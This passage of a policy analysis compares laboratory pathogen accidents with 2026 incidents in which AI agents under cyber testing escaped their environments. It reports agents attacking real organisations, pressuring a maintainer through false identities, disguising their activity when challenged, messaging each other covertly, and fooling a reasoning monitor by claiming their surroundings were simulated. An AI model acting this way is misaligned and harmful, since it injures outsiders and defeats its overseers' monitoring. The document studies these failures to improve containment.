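The CDC's own review found that the team had used a method nobody had validated for anthrax, which forms tough spores. The team had no approved written plan, and it had used a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have worked. These specialists needed the FBI check to work with anthrax, but the check was irrelevant to all of these errors.

In both accidents, trained people wrongly assumed they had neutralised a hazard, then moved it to a place with weaker precautions. The mistake was not unusual. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office looked for cases since 2003 in which laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen completely. Regulators knew of ten, and the office found eleven more.

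The third case may have been far larger, but its cause is uncertain. In 1977 a strain of H1N1 influenza that had disappeared twenty years earlier returned in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. Influenza changes constantly as it passes between people, but this strain was almost identical to viruses from around 1950, so it had very probably been kept frozen since then. It mainly affected people in their mid-twenties or younger, who had no immunity to it, and its descendants circulated until 2009.

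In 1978, experts convened by the World Health Organization discounted a laboratory accident as the source of the strain, because the laboratories concerned said that they had not been working with such a virus. Rozo and Gronvall (2015) argued that a vaccine trial or a faulty vaccine was more likely than a simple escape, because the strain had appeared in several places at about the same time and a 1976 outbreak of swine flu at an American army base had renewed interest in H1N1 vaccines. The virologist Peter Palese has passed on a Chinese colleague's account of trials that exposed several thousand military recruits to live virus. Nobody has published records that would show which explanation is correct.

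On either account, the people responsible were professionals with a legitimate purpose who would have passed vetting of their identity and intent. The accounts point to different remedies, however, because better containment could prevent an escape but would not stop scientists who chose to give people a live virus.

### Accidents with AI in expert hands

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an accident while using its privileged access to advanced models for the intended purpose. In July 2026, it tested how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and left internet access open to find out the most the models could do.

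According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run, out of 35.

In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when somebody challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent harmful files and messages to real people, and left notes that later agents in the test found and used. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious opened a copy only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several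 cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the 28th, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. AISI identified several causes. The task was very hard, and in some runs a configuration error made it appear unsolvable within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was watching the runs live. AISI had also accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and had not reconsidered it quickly enough.

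Anthropic's own testing programme had a different fault. Anthropic says that the instructions for an outside partner's exercises wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access, and that the four incidents mentioned earlier took place over seven runs of these exercises. In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and it used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations in the first group of incidents, and that neither had noticed anything. If victims don't notice such accidents, public counts will be too low, as they are for laboratory infections.

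The largest known accident happened inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing several models, with reduced safeguards, on 898 difficult hacking tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet, and searched for the answers in the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Over several days, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. They also gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) also found that they had used exposed credentials for four accounts on other services.

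OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, its security staff fixed an outage the agents had caused and let the tests resume without understanding what the agents had been doing. The break-in at Hugging Face was under way by 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the next day the company realised its models were responsible.

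The three organisations that lost control of these models are among those that know them best, so expertise does not prevent such accidents. It is much harder to say how often they happen. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of AISI's runs, while Anthropic's first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found only a handful of cases. These figures measure different things. AISI ran a hard, partly faulty exercise with open internet access, and later agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. Most of Anthropic's transcripts presumably came from exercises in which the isolation held.

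Another fair objection is that approved customers work differently from these testers. AISI stresses that the configurations it tested are not commercially available. Most Defense Access users review code or analyse malware, so they have little reason to leave an agent running an attack for a day. Red Team customers are a closer match because they use models with loosened safeguards to attack networks, and a customer who gets the target wrong attacks somebody else's systems.

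Fear of criminal punishment does little to prevent such accidents. US prosecutors must show that a hacker knew the access was unauthorised, and CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) points out that no one at the companies involved told an agent to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not use current hacking law in such cases. Another lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, thought ignorance would become a weaker excuse each time such an incident happened. Regulators or civil courts may still make carelessness expensive, giving approved organisations a reason to take precautions.

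### How far the laboratory comparison goes

In both the laboratory accidents and the AI testing accidents, skilled people were doing authorised work. Most incidents did little or no lasting damage, but a few could have been very serious. Anthropic and its partner believed that a test environment was offline, and the scientists in Beijing and Atlanta believed that their samples were dead. In each case, people took fewer precautions because of an assumption they had not checked.

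Pathogens and AI agents differ in what happens after the first mistake. An AI agent that cannot finish its task may try one route after another, while a virus in a lab has no such ability to search for a way out. At OpenAI, the agents also shared what they found, so one discovery helped many of them. Anyone can copy software, or an exploit that an agent has written, around the world in seconds. A pathogen needs a host, but once it has one it can spread without further help, which none of these models did.

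The people in charge also can't count on the model to notice that something is wrong. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. By contrast, a laboratory technician who knew that a step would hurt a stranger would normally stop.

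Limiting the number of people also does less to prevent accidents with AI than in laboratories, where accidents depend on how many people handle the pathogen and how often. One person can start hundreds of AI agent runs. Suppose a Red Team organisation has the maximum of 75 users, and each starts 20 long runs a day. Even if only one run in 100,000 went out of bounds, a rate invented for this example, that organisation alone would have an accident about every two months.

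AI accidents are easier to deal with in other respects. AISI shut down every run within an hour of its alert, then worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left. Investigators can also replay an AI accident many times with one condition changed, but nobody can repeat the Beijing outbreak to see which precaution would have stopped it.

All the AI accidents described here concern hacking. In biology, an approved scientist's accident would still happen in a lab, and nobody appears to have publicly traced one to a model's advice. A model could make such accidents more likely by leading scientists to work outside their field, where they are less able to spot a bad protocol. Some users in Anthropic's tests carried Mythos 5.1's errors forward. But a good model might have warned the Atlanta team that its method was unsuitable for spores. It is unclear which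 effect is larger.

### What lowers the accident rate

Laboratories match their precautions to the danger. The Congressional Research Service describes four biosafety levels, each adding precautions to the one below. At the lowest, people work on open benches with microbes that rarely make anyone ill. At the second, staff are trained to handle pathogens and use cabinets for anything that might splash or form a mist. The third adds special engineering, and the fourth is for often fatal diseases that have no vaccine or treatment.

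The history of Fort Detrick suggests that precautions of this kind work. The Army's biological weapons programme there recorded 456 work-related infections and three deaths between 1943 and 1969, or about 17 infections a year. The defensive laboratory that succeeded it confirmed five infections between 1989 and 2002, about one every three years. The fall is large, but it is unclear how much training or containment contributed, because the weapons programme employed more people and grew pathogens in much larger quantities, and vaccines also improved.

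Reporting is harder to judge, because a laboratory that starts reporting honestly will seem to have become more dangerous. Reporting is valuable for what other people learn from it. After the anthrax failures, US regulators began requiring laboratories to validate their methods for killing select agents, which addresses the step that went wrong in Atlanta. Warnings also have to reach the people who can act on them, and the signs that OpenAI's team saw in May did not.

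For AI, replays give more direct evidence. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with its public product's software and instructions. It also calculated that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

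That last result is a problem for vetted access, because an exemption loosens those classifiers. A programme that removes them needs substitutes, which are less dependable. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. In all these tests, the companies also had the benefit of hindsight, because they knew which accidents they were trying to catch.

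Better models also help, but they still need containment. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. AISI (2026) therefore holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the accident. By October it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned its exercises, and was able to resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. It is too early to tell how much these changes have reduced the risk.

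Approved customers face similar but lighter demands. Applicants for Anthropic's upper two security tiers attest that they control outbound network traffic, which is close to the precaution missing from AISI's tests. Anthropic could check this by asking applicants to run a harmless program in the environment where their agents will work and see whether it can reach an outside address. The test takes minutes and would probably have exposed the open connection at Anthropic's partner before Claude used it.

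## How well do experts judge the risks of their own work?

An approved scientist still has to judge whether to run an experiment, trust a protocol or publish a result, and may be overconfident.

Overconfidence is the gap between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. Suppose a researcher judges 100 laboratory steps to be safe, each with 99% confidence. The researcher should then expect about one of them to be unsafe. If ten are unsafe, the gap is only nine percentage points, but there are ten times as many unsafe steps as the researcher expected.

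### When experts are well calibrated

Some specialists judge probabilities very well. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when American weather forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained about 70% of the time. Doctors did much worse in a 1981 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead. When they were nearly 90% sure that a patient with a cough had pneumonia, they were right only about one time in five. Some of that gap may have been caution, since missing a case of pneumonia is worse than suspecting one wrongly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected political experts' predictions for about two decades, found that roughly 15% of the events they had called impossible happened.

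Feedback explains much of the difference. A weather forecaster makes a prediction every day and soon learns whether it was right. A biologist who thinks an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of starting an outbreak gets almost no feedback. Even if the true risk were 1 in 100 a year, the biologist would have a 74% chance of working for 30 years without an outbreak, and might take this as proof that the estimate was right.

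A stake in the answer can also distort an expert's estimate. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers were roughly right. They knew the hardware better, and they were probably under less pressure to defend the programme.

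### The dispute over enhanced influenza

Virologists have disagreed about the risks of their work far more widely than people at NASA did. In 2011, Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States submitted papers describing altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to learn which mutations might let bird flu cause a pandemic.

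In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the public health researchers Lipsitch and Inglesby used American accident records to estimate the risk of such work. High-security laboratories had reported four staff infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. In published models, one infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work.

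Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. These ranges imply about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths, although their paper gives the range as 2 million to 1.4 billion. They acknowledged that the calculation might overstate the risk, since most of these experiments take place in laboratories with extra precautions. It might also understate the risk, because they had to divide by the time worked in all registered laboratories, including less secure ones.

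Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, calculated that an infection would spread beyond his ten-person facility less than once in 33 billion years, about 40 million times less often than Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply. He used the same accident records as they did, then repeatedly divided the estimated risk to account for his laboratory's precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, objected to every step.

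| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Divides the risk by about | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counts infections per worker, and only those with viruses | 14 | Drops bacterial infections but keeps the time spent on bacteria |
| Airtight cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | Past infection rates already reflect vaccination |
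| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Past infection rates already reflect prompt treatment |
| Vaccinated, treated staff would shed less virus | 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more likely |
| Quarantine | 100 | No data support this, and staff may not notice an infection |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Fouchier had earlier called it extremely dangerous |

Three round numbers in this table, 10, 100 and 100, lower the estimate by a factor of 100,000. Fouchier wrote that nobody knew how much the cabinets and training helped, but he assumed they made infections at least ten times rarer. A well-run laboratory with vaccinated staff is surely safer than an average one, but most of his precautions protect only the people inside it. In three CDC accidents in 2014, including the anthrax one described earlier, staff sent out dangerous material because they believed it was harmless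 or did not know it was contaminated. Vaccinating those staff would not have protected the recipients.

Fouchier also pointed out that a decade of similar influenza experiments had produced no recorded infections. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if ten laboratories had each done such work for ten years without an infection, that record would still be compatible with a rate of up to 3% per laboratory-year, fifteen times the rate that Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

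A very low risk estimate also has to allow for the chance that the calculation is wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Fouchier made a serious mistake and the true risk is at the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. The overall risk is then about one in a million per year, more than 30,000 times his figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so including more safety precautions in the calculation would hardly lower it.

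Fouchier declared that he worked in the field and held a related patent. Lipsitch and Inglesby had already argued publicly against the experiments, so they were not neutral either. Their estimate is more credible because it relies on fewer untested assumptions, but it is still rough. An AI company that asked an approved virologist about a project's risk could get either answer, even from people who had read the same records.

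### Forecasting the risk from AI

Experts have also misjudged how quickly AI would change the risks in their field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched one by April 2025, within months of the survey.

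The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level on the test. If AI let half of non-experts make a live influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25% a year. That fell to 0.4% if developers also had to keep their models' files private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI.

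That forecast supports keeping models on hosted services, which vetted access requires. But the survey covered the measures together, so it does not show how much of the benefit comes from controlling access to AI and how much from screening DNA orders. It also concerned help for non-experts, not what happens when a company loosens safeguards for approved scientists. Nobody can check the epidemic forecasts yet, and the only prediction that can be checked so far gave a date at least five years too late.

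In a 2026 follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices.

| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
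| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst predictions, even though they knew the laboratory work best. They may have forgotten how hard the tasks are for a beginner. With only 17 virologists, the differences between groups could be due to chance, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions. This time the experts overestimated the danger, whereas in 2025 they had underestimated how fast AI would progress. Expertise in virology evidently does not guarantee good predictions about AI or about novices.

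After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast for 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of forecasts also narrowed after people saw the results and each other's predictions. This suggests that feedback and discussion make experts agree more, though not necessarily that they make experts more accurate.

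### When the most optimistic person decides

Even if experts are right on average, some will be too optimistic. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this matters when any member of a group can act alone. If an action would do more harm than good, it will still happen if one member thinks otherwise and acts. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic member, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that person is likely to be. This "unilateralist's curse" can occur without bad intentions, so checking experts for malice does not prevent it.

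One of their examples is the grazier Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, reportedly because they could "do little harm". Many other people could have brought in rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The arithmetic is simple. Let *p* be the chance that one person wrongly decides to go ahead. That person holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* people decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore:

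1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each of the 75 users allowed in Anthropic's Red Team tier had a 1% chance of making the same serious misjudgement, the chance that at least one would make it would be 1 − 0.99^75, or about 53%. For the 25 users allowed in the Specialized tier, it would be about 22%. The 1% is only an illustration, but a low error rate for each person can still be too high for a group.

The formula assumes that people's errors are independent, which they rarely are. If the 75 users worked in 15 teams of five and each team always decided together, the chance that anyone goes ahead would fall to about 14%. If all 75 thought exactly alike, it would be 1%, but in that 1% of cases all of them would go ahead. Scientists who trained together, read the same papers and ask the same AI model for advice will tend to make the same errors. Shared errors make it less likely that anyone goes ahead,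 but also less likely that a colleague will notice the mistake.

People can also correct for the unilateralist's curse if they know about it. Someone who thinks an action is worthwhile can ask why nobody else in a position to take it has done so. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, two people who can each act alone should demand stronger evidence of a benefit than one person would, and four should demand considerably stronger evidence.

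### The decision to publish the horsepox synthesis

The horsepox work mentioned earlier is a good test of how well this model fits a real decision. David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta built the extinct virus from manufactured DNA, with money from the drug company Tonix, as a possible step towards a safer smallpox vaccine. In January 2018 they published the method, which could also help someone recreate smallpox.

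Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, defended their work on synthetic horsepox. They called the risk "clear, if unquantifiable" but argued that skilled scientists could already find the essential information in earlier papers, and that others would lack the training and equipment to use it. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that the paper reporting that work made smallpox easier to build and that the benefits did not justify this. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, thought the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine was weak and the business case weaker.

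The decision resembles the unilateralist's curse in that scientists who thought the work too dangerous could not stop a team that disagreed. Once one team had made the virus and one journal had accepted the paper, objections from others could not keep the method secret.

However, the team involved others in the decision. Noyce and Evans say that they got their institution's approval, informed the World Health Organization, commissioned a legal review and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. The model also assumes that publishing was a mistake, which is unclear. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026), many molecular biologists could carry out the method, which supports the critics. But the same review describes how the paper led the US government and DNA suppliers to consider stronger screening. Nobody is known to have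 used the method to make smallpox, but too few years have passed for that to show who was right.

### What experts notice and what reviewers add

Experts still recognise hazards that a beginner would not think to look for. The shuttle engineers did, and in Anthropic's tests specialists caught problems in a model's plans that other biologists missed. Experts have also restrained themselves. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The pause held until February 1975, when they agreed on safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California. A company that excluded experts from its programme would lose this judgement.

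Outside review can keep the benefit of expertise while making one person's error less likely to matter. If reviewers caught nine out of ten mistaken decisions to go ahead, each of the 75 users in the earlier example would have a 0.1% chance of wrongly going ahead, and the chance that at least one did would fall from 53% to about 7%.

Review did change decisions in the influenza dispute. The US government's biosecurity advisory board, whose voting members come from fields including public health, law enforcement and publishing, at first judged that the risks of publishing the two papers in full outweighed the benefits. It advised removing key details, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, the board supported publication, though six of the 18 members who voted on Fouchier's paper disagreed.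 The researchers had also paused their experiments that January for 60 days, and they later extended the pause to about a year. But they decided themselves when it was safe to resume, although they had the strongest interest in doing so.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and they may share the applicant's assumptions if they come from the same field. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) therefore recommended publishing reviews before the experiments begin, so that outsiders could challenge them. A review that starts when a paper is ready can delay publication, but it is too late to prevent a laboratory accident. Committee review also slows useful research, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that people who defied their peers have often done good.

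Reviewers' decisions also need to be final. If a scientist can take a rejected project to another university, country or AI company until someone approves it, the most optimistic reviewer decides, and the unilateralist's curse applies again. The shared exclusion lists that Feldman and colleagues propose would help more if they also covered projects rejected on safety grounds.

An AI company could require outside review for the few biology projects where an error could start an outbreak, and let approved scientists do routine work without it. It could also ask approved users to predict results they will soon learn, such as whether a test will find live virus in a sample they believe is dead. Comparing these predictions with the results would give scientists some of the feedback that weather forecasters get, and would show the company whose confidence to trust.

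## Does a head start for approved users help before the capability spreads?

A restriction that will eventually fail can still help if defenders fix enough weaknesses first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) made this argument in April, when the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Anthropic thought "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", and wanted the makers of the most important software to find its flaws before criminals could. It committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

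For the plan to work, defenders must find the flaws that attackers would later find, write fixes and get people to install them, all before attackers have a comparable model.

### Why a head start helps more with software than with disease

Once a programmer has fixed a flaw, copying the fix takes almost no effort, and it protects everyone who installs it. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it, and the maintainers have now fixed it. A criminal who gets an equally good model next year will not be able to use that flaw against an updated machine.

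Vaccines take much longer because their makers have to know which pathogen to protect against, test the product on people, manufacture it and get it to each person. With Covid-19, about eleven months passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the first authorisation of a vaccine that had passed large trials, which was exceptionally fast. Early detection does not protect anyone by itself, but it can save time if health services have set up sampling and sequencing before the outbreak.

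Defenders also need different things in cybersecurity and biology. Attackers and defenders both have to find a software flaw before they can exploit or repair it, so a defender without the best model is at a disadvantage. Much of the best preparation for a pandemic, such as protective masks, cleaner indoor air and spare vaccine factories, requires no knowledge of how to make a virus spread better. Governments could use a delay to build these defences even if no scientist had access to the most dangerous capabilities. Some vaccine research would benefit from that access, but in biology the head start is mainly a reason for delay, while in cybersecurity it is also a reason to give defenders the model.

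### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

In June, roughly 150 organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, joined the first 50 in Project Glasswing, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October, Anthropic moved existing members into the Specialized tier of its Cyber Verification Program.

The partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 severe ones (rated high or critical), according to Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them severe. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* gives Anthropic's later total for April to July as at least 129,000 verified flaws, more than 33,000 of them severe.

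That total comes from a survey of some of the partners, and fewer than half of them disclosed how many flaws they had fixed. The number of flaws fixed across all the partners, which is the most important figure for judging the head start, is therefore unknown.

Some partners appear to have repaired many flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 severe flaws published by notable organisations in June and 2,500 in July, about five times the monthly record from before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Organisations usually publish a flaw once they have a repair, so the July figure suggests a great deal of repair work. How much of it was due to Glasswing is unclear,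 because other organisations were also searching their code with public models.

Repairs are easier to track in open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. It often reports the flaws it finds to volunteers. Openwall (2026), which runs a mailing list on open-source security, recorded the figures that Anthropic's dashboard showed in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard on 2 November. The figures include flaws found by other Claude models.

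| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an independent check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, maintainers patched about three, and the backlog tripled. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of those reports after more than five months. Some of the reports were probably mistaken or trivial and needed no patch, and Anthropic misses some repairs that maintainers make without announcing them. Still, it seems that volunteers could not keep up.

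Anthropic wrote in May that a severe flaw took two weeks on average to patch. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 severe flaws Anthropic had reported. The average presumably covers only those 75, so it would be far too low for the rest.

VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts fewer repairs than Anthropic's 629. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 217 fixes, with just 15 new ones between September and November, based on entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's figure also includes flaws for which maintainers released a patch without replying to the report, according to the German news site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). By that broader measure, maintainers patched 208 flaws in the same two months. The broader measure is better for judging risk, but it still amounts to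 only one in eight of the reported flaws.

Checking flaws more carefully before reporting them may help. KIberblick runs its own, much smaller AI search for flaws and verifies each one before sending it to a maintainer. It reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. But these checks take time, and Anthropic says human review is the step that limits its own programme. Companies that repair their own code can also move faster than volunteers. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

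### Why findings do not measure reduced risk

Most of the findings on Anthropic's dashboard are still unconfirmed. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 and confirmed 94% of those, but a confirmed flaw can still be unimportant. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them severe, while the maintainers rated 51.3% severe. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, it reported five flaws as confirmed. After hours of checking, the lead developer accepted one, of low severity.

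Attackers also use very few of the flaws that anyone finds. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks using two of them. In a wider set of 1,061 flaws found with AI, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, which Todd reports is roughly the usual rate. If the same rate applied to the partners' 33,000 severe findings, about 430 would have led to attacks without the head start. Preventing those attacks could still be a large benefit, because a single flaw in common software can expose thousands of organisations. But the low rate does not show whether Glasswing prevented attacks, because it would be low whether defenders fixed the dangerous flaws in time or attackers were never interested in them.

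A patch protects nobody until people install it, and neither the partner survey nor the dashboard counts installations. As a hypothetical example, suppose defenders find 60% of the flaws that attackers would later use and patch half of those in time, and 70% of users install the patches. That would remove only 21% of the original exposure. Because the percentages multiply, finding many flaws may reduce risk only slightly.

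Many weaknesses are outside this pipeline. Mascellino (2026), in *Armadin Tests Find 88% of Severe Flaws Outside Vendor Advisories*, reports on break-in tests that the security company Armadin ran for its clients. Of the severe problems it found, 88% were not in any software vendor's notice, so an organisation that installed every patch would still have had most of them. One firm's clients are not a representative sample, but the result is a reason to expect patching to reduce risk less than the number of patches suggests.

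A long list of unrepaired flaws can even add to the danger, because an attacker who obtained it would not need to search for them. Anthropic reduces this risk by publishing only a coded fingerprint of each flaw until it is ready to release the details. Maintainers can't always keep reports private, though. In October, curl was receiving so many reports that it decided to accept those of low or medium severity only in public, where attackers can read them as soon as the developers do.

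Anthropic also plans to give maintainers less time. From January 2027, under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it will aim to share severe flaws publicly with defenders 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. It can extend the deadline by 14 days if a repair is under way. A shorter deadline makes sense if others are likely to find the same flaw soon. It may also persuade companies to hurry, but volunteers who already have a backlog may miss it.

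In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" through Glasswing. It began offering free scans to open-source projects on request, and help to defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

### How long the head start lasts

In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. At least one rival was close much sooner. In July, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's models chained together at least three previously unknown flaws during an accidental break-in at Hugging Face, according to Epoch AI.

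Tests by the UK's AISI also show that a second company clearly passed the level of Mythos Preview within eight months. In spring, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks. On 1 December, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated network, unaided, in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. A real, well-defended company would be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no active defenders, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

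The head start lasts until attackers can use a comparable model, either because its safeguards are weak or because its weights are open. A rival that matches the capability but also restricts access does not end it. The commentator who considered the Chinese model GLM 5.3 equal to Mythos 5 would put the end within about six months of Glasswing's start, though defenders may have had longer if he or she overrated GLM 5.3. The biologist who argued for wide access expected Chinese models to catch up in less than a year. Neither estimate gives defenders several years.

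Distillation, which copies a model by training another on its answers, can shorten the head start. Anthropic found that dangerous abilities can carry over even when few of the answers concern dangerous subjects. This is plausible because hacking draws on general programming and reasoning skills. A filter that blocks only questions about hacking will not stop a rival from copying those skills.

The head start therefore depends partly on what a company sells to the public. Zhipu turned to other public models when Fable 5's safeguards frustrated it. Restricting Mythos 5 to vetted users could not prevent that.

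The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that the restricted model gave defenders a special advantage. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and complains that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic concedes that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting them. The AISI tests support Anthropic's claim that Mythos is better at carrying out attacks. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. That was not a controlled comparison, as Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

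If defenders could have found most of the same flaws with public models, attackers could have too, and the head start was shorter than the release dates suggest. VulnCheck reports that findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November. Some may be repeats within Anthropic's own lists, but others may be flaws that somebody else found first. Garrity also counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

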